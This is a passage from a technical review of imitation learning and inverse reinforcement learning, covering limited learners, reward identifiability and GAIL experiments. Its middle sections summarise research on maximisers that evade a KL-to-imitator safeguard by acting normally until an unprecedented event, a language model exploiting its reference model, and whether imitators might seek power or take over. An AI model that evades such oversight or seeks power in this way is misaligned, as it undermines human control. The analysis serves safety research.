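Feature moments can express that resemblance. If the only feature is the success rate, the best match is $q = 0.95$, which is nearly what the human wants.

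Now add the average duration as a second feature. Assume that a failure also takes 3 seconds, so the human averages 3 seconds per trial and the robot averages $3 + 7q$. With a weight of $w$ per second on duration, the squared mismatch and the stacking probability that minimises it are

$$(q - 0.95)^2 + w^2(7q)^2, \qquad q = \frac{0.95}{1 + 49w^2}.$$

The robot stacks the blocks in 47.5% of trials at $w = 1/7$ and in 1.9% at $w = 1$. If an engineer left the weight at 1 but recorded duration in minutes instead of seconds, the robot would succeed about 94% of the time.

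The demonstrations are the same in every case and do not determine $w$. The engineer decides how much a slow success is worth by choosing the features and their weights, and this choice is a judgement about what the human was trying to achieve.

Even the good match, on success rate, makes the robot copy the human's failures. If the robot could stack the blocks slowly every time, it would still have to knock over the pile in one trial out of 20 to match the human's rate. In his essay on Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, also on Arbital, Christiano argues more generally that their method can never outperform the expert and will reproduce any quirk that the features can measure.

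One way to avoid this is to penalise the robot only for doing worse than the human. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues define the best policy available to a limited learner in this way:

$$\pi^\star = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi}\; \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\; \big[J(\pi_E, r) - J(\pi, r)\big].$$

The engineer can compare policies by their largest shortfall from the demonstrator on any candidate reward in $\mathcal{R}$, and choose the policy for which it is smallest. If success is the only candidate reward, the robot should stack the blocks every time, which puts its success rate 5 percentage points above the human's. If $\mathcal{R}$ also contains a reward for finishing within 4 seconds, whether or not the blocks are stacked, the robot's shortfall is $0.95 - q$ on success and $q$ on speed. The best compromise is then $q = 0.475$, the same as with $w = 1/7$. The engineer no longer has to pick weights,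 but does have to decide which rewards the human might plausibly have.

Christiano gives another example of this problem, from a video game. The human player sometimes collects a star, which the learner can't do. The classifier in Abbeel and Ng's method may learn to label any player who collects a star as human. Training then rewards the learner for going after stars, and the learner may finish with very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score.

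### Covering the human's habits or picking one

The human in the block-stacking case has two habits, stacking quickly and dropping the pile, and a robot trained with reverse KL learns the one it can copy. Ke and colleagues recommended reverse KL for demonstrators who have several good ways of doing a task, like the driver who can swerve around either side of a tree.

Ke and colleagues tested the recommendation on a choice among three actions, where the demonstrator picks *a* or *b* equally often and never *c*. The learner could always pick *a*, always pick *b*, or use a fixed mixture of all three actions. With exact divergences, reverse KL selected a single action, while forward KL and Jensen-Shannon selected the mixture. In a second version, the learner could adjust its probabilities gradually. Training on reverse KL gave one of the demonstrator's actions a probability of 77%, whereas training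 on the other two divergences gave *c* a probability of 22%. The results were similar in a three-by-three grid with a bad square in the middle. The learner went around one side of the square with reverse KL and through it with the other two.

These environments are tiny. With enough noise in the learner's actions, even reverse KL stops favouring a single habit, and Jensen-Shannon can go either way. Still, the recommendation makes sense if every habit is acceptable. Ke and colleagues call picking one habit predictable and safe, since the demonstrator has already behaved in much the same way. But that resemblance isn't enough in the block-stacking case, where the robot behaves much as the demonstrator did and still always fails.

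Reverse KL is a good choice only if the easiest habits to copy are also good ones. Suppose the recordings come from several workers, and the careless ones use simpler movements. A limited learner might match the careless workers closely and the careful ones badly, and reverse KL could then lead it to copy the careless ones even if most workers were careful.

### Changing the demonstration

A defender of plain imitation could say that the robot is just a bad predictor. On this view, imitation means predicting the human's next action and updating the predictions as data come in, which approximately minimises forward KL. With enough data and a good enough approximation, the imitator learns every human skill it is able to learn, but finding its own way of stacking blocks goes beyond imitation.

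This works for errors that shrink with more data or computing power, but the robot's error doesn't shrink, because the robot could predict the human's movements perfectly and still be unable to make them. If slow stacking counts as more than imitation, people who train robots on demonstrations often want more than imitation.

The human could instead demonstrate by remote control, sending the same kinds of output as the machine would. *Against mimicry* suggests this as a way to define what it means for a human to be in the machine's situation. If the arm needs 10 seconds, so does he, and he will demonstrate a slow stack. Where he controls the robot badly, another AI system can help by handling the basic motions.

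Remote control narrows the gap but may not close it. As Espinosa-Dice and colleagues note, wear and manufacturing flaws create differences even between robots of the same make and model. The human may also know things the machine can't perceive. For example, a driver can understand a hand gesture at an intersection that a car's sensors may miss.

Christiano's fuller proposal, in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, is that the human should look for a way of doing the task that the machine can copy. The game has three players: Hugh, the human; Arthur, the AI system learning the task; and Eva, a classifier that guesses which of the two produced a given attempt. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh, while Hugh must always accomplish the task but otherwise tries to pass for Arthur.

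With the blocks, Eva soon learns that fast stacks come from Hugh, so Hugh slows down to 10 seconds. Because he has to succeed, his demonstrations contain no collapses, and Eva can now identify Arthur when a stack collapses. Arthur then looks most like Hugh by stacking slowly. In the video game, Hugh would stop collecting stars.

This gets the right answer without a weight on duration because Hugh supplies the judgement himself, knowing that the blocks must be stacked but speed is optional. Nobody has to write a formula for success either, although Eva must be able to learn to tell success from failure.

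The method only works for tasks that Hugh and Arthur can each do in a way Eva can't tell apart from the other's. Arbital calls this the "intersection" of their abilities, and it can be much smaller than what either can do alone. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, the intersection includes no way of moving. Hugh also needs to understand what gives him away, so Eva's model must be fairly transparent or give detailed feedback. For a complicated task, he might need AI assistants just to work out how to behave like Arthur.

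Espinosa-Dice and colleagues reach a related conclusion by a different route. Some algorithms speed up learning by starting the learner's practice in situations from the expert's recordings, but this can waste effort if the learner can't reach those situations by itself. For example, a humanoid robot might be able to finish a backflip from halfway through but not start one. The researchers prove that practice can be more efficient if it also starts from situations that the best available policy would visit. They suggest that many mediocre demonstrations from a similar robot may provide better starting points than an expert's, though the expert still defines good performance.

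### Falling back on maximisation

*Against mimicry* ends with a simpler option, in which the robot maximises a score instead of matching the human's behaviour. The score could be a reward inferred from that behaviour, or a rater's assessment of how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour. Either could give the robot appropriate credit for stacking slowly. Christiano calls this approach sensible and the only well-understood response, but he would like to avoid the problems that come with maximisation.

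The main problem is that the reward may be wrong. A matching robot gains nothing by exceeding the human's average on any feature, whereas a maximising robot pushes each rewarded feature as far as it will go, at the expense of anything the reward leaves out. A common safeguard is to penalise the maximiser's reverse KL divergence from an imitator of the human. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how imitation error can defeat this safeguard.

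Suppose the human never performs some dangerous action, but the imitator cannot rule it out and gives it a probability of 1%. By the usual measure this is an excellent imitator, with a forward KL divergence of only 0.01 nats. A maximiser that also takes the action 1% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the human. If the maximiser always takes the action, its penalty for each such choice is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats, which a large enough reward would outweigh.

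Cohen and colleagues prove that more data may not help much. Their ideal Bayesian imitator gives each possible program for the human's behaviour a prior weight of $2^{-\text{length}}$. Any program that fits the data can be extended with an instruction to maximise reward once some unprecedented event happens. The extended program has made the same predictions so far, so the data can't lower its weight relative to the original's. If the instruction takes 20 extra bits, the extended program keeps at least about a millionth of the original's weight. An agent that behaves normally until the event and then maximises reward therefore incurs a total penalty of at most about 20 bits, however long it runs.

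As the recordings grow, the simplest events that have never happened get more complicated, so the extra instruction gets longer, but more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. The theorem concerns an idealised predictor that searches through all programs, which no real network does. Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model with a penalty for straying from Mixtral, a purely predictive model, and found that the trained model exploited Mixtral's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour. They describe the result as bad, though not catastrophic.

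An error that does little harm in an imitator can do a lot of harm in a maximiser built on top of it. If the error makes the imitator take a dangerous action one time in 100, the maximiser may systematically select that action.

### Whether resembling a human is a safe target

If maximisation is so risky, it may be reasonable to avoid it even if the imitator then fails to stack some blocks. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. They write that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept its extinction. A system that took control and accepted extinction would be a terrible imitation of a human, and easy to tell apart from one. Training a system to be indistinguishable from humans therefore gives it a safe target, and they expect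 an advanced learner to get close to it.

The robot that always fails is useless, but it is consistent with this argument because it does nothing that the human wouldn't do. The argument is about avoiding catastrophe, which is a much weaker requirement than preserving the demonstrator's intent.

But their premise about control is weaker than it looks. No human has taken control of humanity at least partly because no human could. An imitator that runs much faster than a person, or in thousands of copies, may get opportunities that its demonstrators never had, and the recordings don't show what those people would have done in that position. The premise about extinction is stronger, since most people wouldn't want humanity to go extinct, whatever their abilities.

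Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, worries that an imitator's errors could make it a less limited planner than the human it copies. Human decisions come partly from planning, so a good imitator should learn to plan. It won't plan exactly as the human does, and if it favours simple explanations, it may leave out the limits on the human's planning. For instance, a person might plan only a certain time ahead, while the imitator learns the same process without the time limit. Such a planner could seek power or resources because they help with almost any goal.

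Cohen and Hutter restate this as the claim that "accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would", and that accomplishing X optimally typically involves gaining control over humanity. They answer that a predictor has to explain all its data. Even people who work hard on a paper don't try to take over the world to make sure it gets finished, so the data are strong evidence against a model that plans optimally. A model that acted like a human in most situations and like an optimal planner in a few would be more complicated than one that always acted like a human. They also expect an advanced learner to make any small change to its model that would improve the fit.

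This is a good answer to the crude worry that the imitator will mistake people for optimal planners. It is less convincing about human limits that the recordings rarely test. If every recorded task took under a day, a planner that looks a day ahead and one that looks a year ahead might behave almost identically on those tasks. A network might also learn to plan before it learns how little effort humans put into planning, in which case it would be most dangerous partway through training.

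In the discussion under his post, Krueger rejected a defence much like Cohen and Hutter's because he thought a near-perfect judge of human behaviour was unlikely to exist in time for the systems he had in mind. But he was unsure how much the problem matters, and one of his own counter-arguments was that an imitator's mistakes may be fairly harmless. His disagreement with Cohen and Hutter is mostly about imitation error. They expect a capable learner to remove the important errors, while he expects some to remain and to lean towards stronger planning.

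An imitator could also try to detect its own errors. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that keeps several plausible models of the demonstrator and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. It lets the demonstrator choose with whatever probability is left over. If one model gives 70% to left and 30% to right, and another gives 40% to left and 60% to right, the imitator goes left 40% of the time, goes right 30% of the time and lets the demonstrator choose the remaining 30% of the time.

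They prove that if an event would be sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, its probability stays bounded with this imitator in charge, and that requests for help become rare. In a simulated travel agency where clients quit if their restaurant recommendations seem wrong, the imitator asked for help about 490 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* recommends using this kind of imitator as the reference point for a maximiser's penalty, since it doesn't give weight to actions merely because it can't rule them out.

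The proof assumes that the demonstrator's true policy is among the models the imitator considers, and that the imitator can carry out the actions it chooses. It deals with uncertainty about what the human would do. The block-stacking robot may have no such uncertainty, and asking the human to choose its next movement wouldn't make its arm faster.

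## What behaviour reveals about rewards in a changed environment

The block-stacking robot couldn't reproduce the human's behaviour because its arm was slow. A change in the transition law can also make the behaviour impossible to reproduce, even for an imitator without such a limitation. Suppose a person has 10 steps, spends 4 of them walking to a mug and stands beside it for the other 6. For an imitator trained to match visitation frequencies, the target is to spend 60% of its time beside the mug. In a larger room, where the walk takes 8 of the 10 steps, it can spend at most 20% of its time there. The old occupancy measure violates the balance equations for the new room, so no policy can produce it.

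Old frequencies can also be attainable in the changed environment but wrong to match. If they measure how long the person stood at each place on the floor, and someone moves the mug to another table, an imitator that stands for 6 steps beside the empty table matches them perfectly.

A reward for being beside the mug avoids both problems, because a planner can use it to work out a new route. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) connects this to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people change their decision rules when regulation changes, so a model of their old decision rules mispredicts what they will do under the new regulation. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tax on financial transactions. Past trades show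 what investors did without the tax, but predicting how they would respond to it requires knowing what they want from trading.

The trouble is that many rewards can explain the same behaviour.

### Rewards that fit equally well

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* describes all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. They always include a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. They also include a reward of 1 for doing whatever the human did and 0 for anything else. Planning with that reward in a new environment repeats the human's old actions, which is no better than cloning.

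Ng and Russell used extra criteria to choose among the candidate rewards. One criterion, described in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, penalises large reward values and so favours rewards that are zero in most situations. But it doesn't distinguish between two equally sparse rewards.

Suppose the mug stands by the door in every recorded room, and the person usually walks there. "Reach the door" and "reach the mug" then reward the same single place, so more recordings from such rooms can't distinguish them. But if the person walks to the window in a recording where the mug is there instead, "reach the door" no longer fits.

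If the person's choices are a little noisy, the new room also helps show how much each thing matters. Say the person picks each option with probability proportional to $e^{\text{reward}}$, and staying put is worth 0. In the original rooms, where the mug is by the door, the person walks to the door 19 times as often as they stay put. This gives only the sum, $w_{\text{mug}} + w_{\text{door}} = \ln 19 \approx 2.94$. In the new room, where the mug is by the window, the person chooses the mug 7 times as often as the door, so $w_{\text{mug}} - w_{\text{door}} = \ln 7 \approx 1.95$. Solving the two equations together, the mug is worth about 2.45 and the door about 0.50.

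A new room helps tell two possible goals apart only if it separates the objects those goals involve. If the mug sits on a red tray in every room, "reach the tray" fits all the recordings as well as "reach the mug" does.

### Potential shaping

The ambiguity goes well beyond objects that happen to stand together. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that one can add a whole family of terms to a reward without changing which policies are optimal. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$, called a *potential*, for each situation. Then replace the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ with

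$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over an infinite trajectory, the added terms cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, because each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The remaining term depends on the starting state, not on the actions taken. Multiplying the reward by a positive number also doesn't change which policies are optimal. Without further assumptions about the environments, any other change can make a suboptimal policy look best in some environment.

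Written this way, potential shaping is harmless under every transition law. But IRL often produces a reward that depends only on the situation and the action. The shaping term is then an average over where the action used to lead:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The old transition law $P$ is now part of the reward, which can do a lot of damage when the law changes.

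Suppose a lift has two buttons. Button 1 always leads to the ground floor and button 2 always leads upstairs. The passenger gets 1 point for each step that starts on the ground floor. If $\Phi = 1$ on the ground floor and $\Phi = 0$ upstairs, the point for being on the ground floor cancels against $-\Phi(s)$, leaving a reward of $\gamma$ for pressing button 1, wherever the passenger is.

In this lift, the rewards "be on the ground floor" and "press button 1" lead to the same behaviour. If an electrician swaps the wires, a passenger maximising the second reward keeps pressing button 1 and stays upstairs permanently. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a start upstairs, this passenger earns none of the 9 points available in total under the first reward.

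### What noise in the choices adds

A reward of zero explains a perfectly optimal demonstrator, but not one who favours better actions without always taking the best. Cao and colleagues assume the demonstrator maximises reward plus $\lambda$ times the randomness (entropy) of the actions. The demonstrator then takes every action some of the time, and better ones more often. The number $\lambda$, often called the temperature, controls how random the choices are.

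Cao and colleagues prove that for any function $v(s)$ there is exactly one reward that produces the observed policy and gives each situation the value $v(s)$:

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi_E(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

The last two terms are potential shaping, with $v = -\Phi$. So even a completely known noisy policy doesn't determine the shaping. With 100 situations and 4 actions, the reward consists of 400 numbers. The policy puts 300 independent constraints on them, which leaves 100 degrees of freedom, one for each situation.

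*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this to general spaces of situations and actions, including continuous ones. In these spaces, the reward is also undetermined wherever the demonstrator has no chance of going.

Behaviour shows the total value of an action, which combines the immediate reward with the value of where the action leads. Changing where actions lead can separate the two. Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations under two transition laws, or two discount factors, determine the reward up to a constant if the two settings differ enough. The constant is harmless because adding it to every reward never changes the choice.

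In the lift example, watching the same passenger before and after the rewiring is enough to rule out "press button 1" as an explanation of their behaviour. It wrongly predicts that the passenger will ride upstairs after the wires are swapped.

A deadline can sometimes replace the second environment. If the reward stays the same over time and the task ends at a known step, the future matters less as the end approaches, so the demonstrator's early and late choices depend on immediate and future reward in different proportions. According to Cao and colleagues, these differences identify the reward up to a constant if the demonstrator can reach every situation by some common step and different sequences of actions lead to sufficiently varied visits to those situations.

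### Testing whether the environments differ enough

Rolland and colleagues turned "differ enough" into a test that a computer can run. Let $P^i_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$, with $n$ situations and $k$ actions. Two demonstrators with the same reward identify it up to a constant if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 P^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 P^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1 P^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2 P^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix} = 2n-1.$$

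The condition means that the two environments share no shaping terms except constants. The two lifts meet it, with a rank of 3. All 100 randomly generated pairs that Rolland and colleagues tried also met it.

Many realistic environments fail the test no matter how many demonstrators one adds, because something in them, like the weather or a market price, changes regardless of what the demonstrators do. For example, a gardener can't affect the rain, so her behaviour doesn't show whether she likes it.

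That is harmless as long as nobody can affect the rain, because a learner that is wrong about how much she likes rain still gardens correctly. If the new environment includes a sprinkler, though, the mistake may start to matter, and the learner can't correct it from the old recordings.

It therefore makes sense to try to learn less than the full reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that demonstrations in two environments are enough to predict behaviour in a particular third one if demonstrations there would not narrow down the reward further. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, where productivity fluctuates regardless of what the firm does, the reward failed the test for full identification. But demonstrations in two settings with small fluctuations were enough to predict the firm's behaviour in a third with fluctuations at least 15 times as large.

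Another option is to restrict the reward to a weighted sum of known features. With sales, existing capital and new investment as the features, the same two settings determined the firm's reward exactly. As with Abbeel and Ng's bound, however, the list of features has to contain everything that matters.

### Demonstrators who work under constraints

Rules and limits also hide preferences. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two actions. These could be a driver's choice between a toll road and an alternative, where her employer allows the toll road on at most three-quarters of trips. The toll road is worth 2 more to her than the alternative. At a temperature of 1, she would choose it on 88% of trips if there were no limit, but the limit keeps her at exactly 75%.

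An observer who doesn't know about the limit infers that the toll road is worth $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ more than the alternative. An observer who knows about it can conclude only that the toll road is worth at least 1.10 more, since any stronger preference would produce the same behaviour. If the employer removes the limit, a learner that settled on 1.10 still takes the toll road on 75% of its trips.

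Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, when demonstrators use every action at least occasionally, a recovered reward is guaranteed to produce the right behaviour under all nearby transition laws and all constraints only if it matches the true reward up to a constant. Data from one demonstrator in one environment can't identify the reward this precisely if any reward is possible, but such data can be enough if the reward is restricted to suitable features.

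### Limited data and nearly identical environments

All these theorems assume that the learner knows the demonstrators' policies exactly. With a finite number of recordings, two environments can pass the rank test and still be useless in practice.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) constructs such a case with two situations, which can be pictured as two lakes. A sailor wants to be in the sun, on a boat that drifts between sun and shade. The rudder does nothing on one lake and has a very slight effect on the other, which is enough to pass the rank test.

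The opposite reward, "be in the shade", explains the sailor's behaviour perfectly on the first lake and almost perfectly on the second, because the sailor's actions hardly matter. On a lake where the rudder works, a learner with that reward would steer out of the sun whenever it could.

The 2024 paper replaces the yes-or-no test with an angle $\theta$ between the two environments' sets of shaping terms, ignoring the constants that they always share. Suppose both demonstrators come within $\hat\varepsilon$ of the best possible score under the recovered reward. Then a policy trained on that reward, under *any* transition law, loses at most

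$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta/2)}$$

of the true reward, with the demonstrators' preference for randomness counted in. The constants $\eta$ and $\sigma$ depend on the problem and on the form of the noise. The theorem requires that demonstrators never rule out an action and that every policy visits every situation with at least some minimum probability. When the angle is small, halving it roughly quadruples the possible loss.

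The constants can be enormous. For entropy noise, the bound contains a factor of $e^{2RH/\lambda}$, where $R$ is the largest reward and $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $R = \lambda$, that factor alone is about 485 million. This is a worst-case bound, so actual transfer may be much better. Still, the theorem is more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for guaranteeing a particular result.

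Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also guarantee that a reward learned from one demonstrator transfers approximately to environments whose shaping terms all lie at small angles to those of the original environment. Someone learning from one environment therefore wants the new environment to be similar to it, while someone learning from two wants those two to differ from each other as much as possible.

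### Choosing where to demonstrate

If the variety of environments matters this much, it may be worth choosing them deliberately. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this. The method first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then collects each new demonstration in the environment where the human's behaviour would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and matter for transfer.

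An environment is informative if a small change in the reward would noticeably change the best policy there. The lake with the broken rudder is completely uninformative by this measure, so no number of demonstrations there would help identify the reward.

After the initial phase, the bound on the loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments. An environment outside that set may add a further loss, from parts of the reward that none of the available environments can reveal. More demonstrations don't reduce this loss. The theorem assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the demonstrator's temperature is known.

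In Villin and colleagues' maze experiments, a version of the method that skipped the initial phase and chose every maze this way did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. The full method caught up with that version after about 60 demonstrations. The selection rule often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A demonstrator who can't reach any goal wanders about evenly, which shows that the reachable squares are all worth the same. In another of their experiments, a reward learned in just one environment did slightly worse in unseen environments than a cloned policy. Inferring a reward is no advantage if the demonstrations don't settle the part of it that matters in the new environment.

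### People who fall short of what they want

The demonstrators in these theorems make random mistakes but not systematic ones, whereas real people forget things, plan badly and hold false beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that these systematic errors create a deeper ambiguity, which no variety of environments can remove.

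They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward into a policy and contains all the person's rationality and irrationality. Any pair with $p(R) = \pi_E$ explains the behaviour. Suppose a person walks to the mug in every room. The person may want the mug and plan well, want nothing and walk to mugs by reflex, or hate mugs and always choose the worst available plan. All three explanations predict the same behaviour in every room, including rooms not yet built.

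Any reward fits any behaviour if the planner outputs that behaviour whatever the reward is. If a machine has no information about the planner, then for every policy it might follow, there is some reward under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Their argument against it goes as follows:

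- Any explanation yields the policy by a short calculation, so it can't be much shorter than the policy itself. The reflex explanation is just the policy with a short wrapper around it, so it is close to the shortest possible.
- Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward gives the same behaviour and hardly changes the length. Simplicity therefore can't tell what people want from the exact opposite.
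- The explanation that people would accept as correct is probably longer, because it has to specify how far a person falls short in each situation.

The last of these is a conjecture. One piece of evidence is an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine, and an explanation of the behaviour has to include such details. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, both between cultures and sometimes with their own earlier judgements, which suggests that behaviour alone doesn't determine what is irrational.

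This step seems the weakest. Human behaviour arises partly from planning towards goals, so the shortest program for it might well contain something like a planner. The correct explanation could then be about as short as the reflex one, or a few bits shorter. Even a few bits can matter. If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, a 10-bit difference gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the shorter one.

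The point about minus signs still holds despite this objection. A planner that maximises rewards and one that minimises costs take equally long to write down, so a learner that found the right program still couldn't determine whether to read it as maximising rewards or minimising costs.

### Telling wants from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. They note that people judge what others want all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions about what is worth wanting and what counts as reasonable behaviour. A machine would need such assumptions too, and it couldn't get them from observing behaviour alone.

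The most common assumption is that people are rational apart from random noise, as in Cao and colleagues' theorem. This rules out the mug-hater, because a rational person who hated mugs would walk away from them. But the learner then treats every systematic mistake as a preference.

Some mistakes matter more than others, and an error in the temperature $\lambda$ is fairly harmless. In Cao and colleagues' formula, doubling both $\lambda$ and $v$ doubles the reward, and a planner that uses the same doubled temperature behaves as before.

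A learner that misjudges someone's patience can get their preferences backwards. Suppose a snack now is worth 1 to someone and dinner is worth 2, but dinner takes 10 minutes and the person discounts by 10% a minute. The delayed dinner is then worth $2 \times 0.9^{10} \approx 0.70$, so the person usually takes the snack. A learner that knows the snack's value and the temperature can correctly infer the 0.70 from the person's choices. But if it assumes a discount of 1% a minute, it concludes that dinner itself is worth $0.70/0.99^{10} \approx 0.77$. When both are ready at once, it therefore serves the snack, even though the person would much prefer dinner.

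Rare actions are also a problem, because the formula takes the logarithm of their probability. Suppose someone would deliberately touch a hot stove one time in a million but does it by accident one time in 1,000. The accidents change the person's behaviour by less than 0.1 percentage points, but a learner that mistakes them for choices underestimates how bad touching the stove is by $\lambda \ln 1000 \approx 6.9\lambda$. If every action had a probability of at least 1%, an error of 0.1 percentage points would shift the inferred reward by at most about $0.1\lambda$.

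Both transfer results, the 2024 theorem for two demonstrators and Villin and colleagues' guarantee, allow for demonstrators who don't quite fit the model, with an extra error that depends on how suboptimal they are. This covers small lapses, but not a demonstrator who is consistently far too impatient.

A designer can model particular mistakes instead. If the learner treats patience as unknown, varying the environment becomes useful again. A person's choices when a snack and a dinner are both ready show which they prefer, and their choices when the delays vary show how impatient they are. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work that infers preferences together with biases of this kind. Their impossibility result doesn't apply here, because the designer has restricted the possible planners. But the designer has to know which mistakes to include. If the person avoids dinner because they falsely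 believe it contains nuts, a model that includes only impatience will still get the preference wrong.

A more flexible approach is to learn the planner from data, starting from a nearly rational one and adjusting it until it fits. Armstrong and Mindermann call an early attempt at this promising. This approach needs less knowledge of psychology, but many planners fit the data equally well, so the result depends on the starting point. A nearly rational start may work poorly for people whose behaviour is far from rational.

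The learner could also use evidence other than behaviour. A single reliable fact, such as that the person would rather not be burned, rules out the explanation that reverses every preference. It doesn't rule out explanations that are right about burns and wrong about everything else, so the learner needs many such facts. It could ask people, but their answers can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

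Finally, one could look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a very strong hand, Bob bets very confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and be judging her chances by the cards. Or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and be judging her chances by his confidence. Her call fits both rewards, even though they are exact opposites.

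If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether it estimates her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it calls when her chances are good or when they are bad. We would still have to make sure that a variable labelled "probability of winning" really represented that probability. For a human Alice, we would first have to find the corresponding activity in her brain.

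## Experiments in simulated control and driving

In a simulator, researchers can choose the demonstrator's goal. They usually train the demonstrator by reinforcement learning on a known reward, hide that reward from the imitator, and then use it to score the imitator's behaviour. They can therefore measure how much of the goal each matching criterion preserves without having to infer what a person wanted.

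### How GAIL learns

Ho and Ermon's 2016 experiments with GAIL set the pattern for much of the later work. GAIL starts with some recordings, an untrained policy network and an untrained classifier $D(s,a)$, which estimates the probability that a situation-action pair came from the learner. It then repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the simulator and record the pairs it produces.
2. Adjust the classifier slightly, raising $D$ on the learner's pairs and lowering it on the demonstrator's.
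3. Treat $\log D(s,a)$ as a cost, and for each action add up the costs from that point on.
4. Make actions with a low total cost more likely, but limit how far the policy can move in one round, because the cost estimates are noisy.

GAIL differs from cloning because it adds up later costs. Cloning wouldn't penalise an action that looks just like the demonstrator's but leads somewhere the demonstrator never went. In GAIL, the classifier distinguishes the later state-action pairs from the demonstrator's, and their cost counts against the action.

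Training the imitator takes a lot of practice in simulation. On most of the larger tasks, Ho and Ermon ran 500 rounds of 50,000 state-action pairs each, or 25 million pairs per task. Their simulated humanoid needed 75 million.

### GAIL against cloning and feature matching

Ho and Ermon tested learners on nine tasks, using about 50 situation-action pairs from each recorded trajectory, so four trajectories gave a learner only about 200 examples. The table shows average total reward on some of the tasks. "Feature matching" means matching feature moments, as Abbeel and Ng do.

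| Task and number of trajectories | Random actions | Cloning | Feature matching | GAIL | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner), 4 | −282 | −494 | 734 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 | −282 | 3,719 | 502 | 4,840 | 4,463 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot), 4 | 14 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Ant (four-legged robot), 4 | −70 | 1,612 | −2,053 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid, 80 | 123 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 10,201 | 9,575 |

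Cloning performed reasonably well on several tasks when it had enough recordings, but GAIL needed far fewer. On the humanoid, GAIL matched the demonstrator at every dataset size, while cloning never exceeded 60% of the demonstrator's performance.

The feature-matching results are more informative about the choice of statistic, because those learners had exactly as much practice as GAIL. On Hopper, feature matching performed as well as the demonstrator. On Ant, it did much worse than random actions, and with 25 trajectories its score fell to −5,122. This fits Ho and Ermon's objection to features that can't express the true objective, a problem that more data doesn't solve.

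Cloning beat GAIL on one task, Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. With four trajectories, cloning scored −11 and GAIL −67. Random actions scored −43 and the demonstrator −4. Rewarding GAIL for varied actions improved its score to −32. The arm can't fall over as a running robot can, so a cloner's small errors probably do less lasting damage.

### Which part of the objective helps

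GAIL differs from cloning in two ways at once. It compares visited situations as well as actions, and it uses a different divergence. Ghasemipour and colleagues built a method called FAIRL to separate the two. FAIRL minimises the forward KL divergence between occupancy measures, which splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_{\pi_E}\,\|\,\rho_\pi) = \mathrm{KL}(d_{\pi_E}\,\|\,d_\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_E}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s))\big].$$

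The second part is the cloning objective, so FAIRL keeps cloning's KL divergence, in the same direction, and adds a penalty for visiting the wrong situations. If the direction of the KL explained why adversarial methods do better than cloning, FAIRL should do about as badly as cloning.

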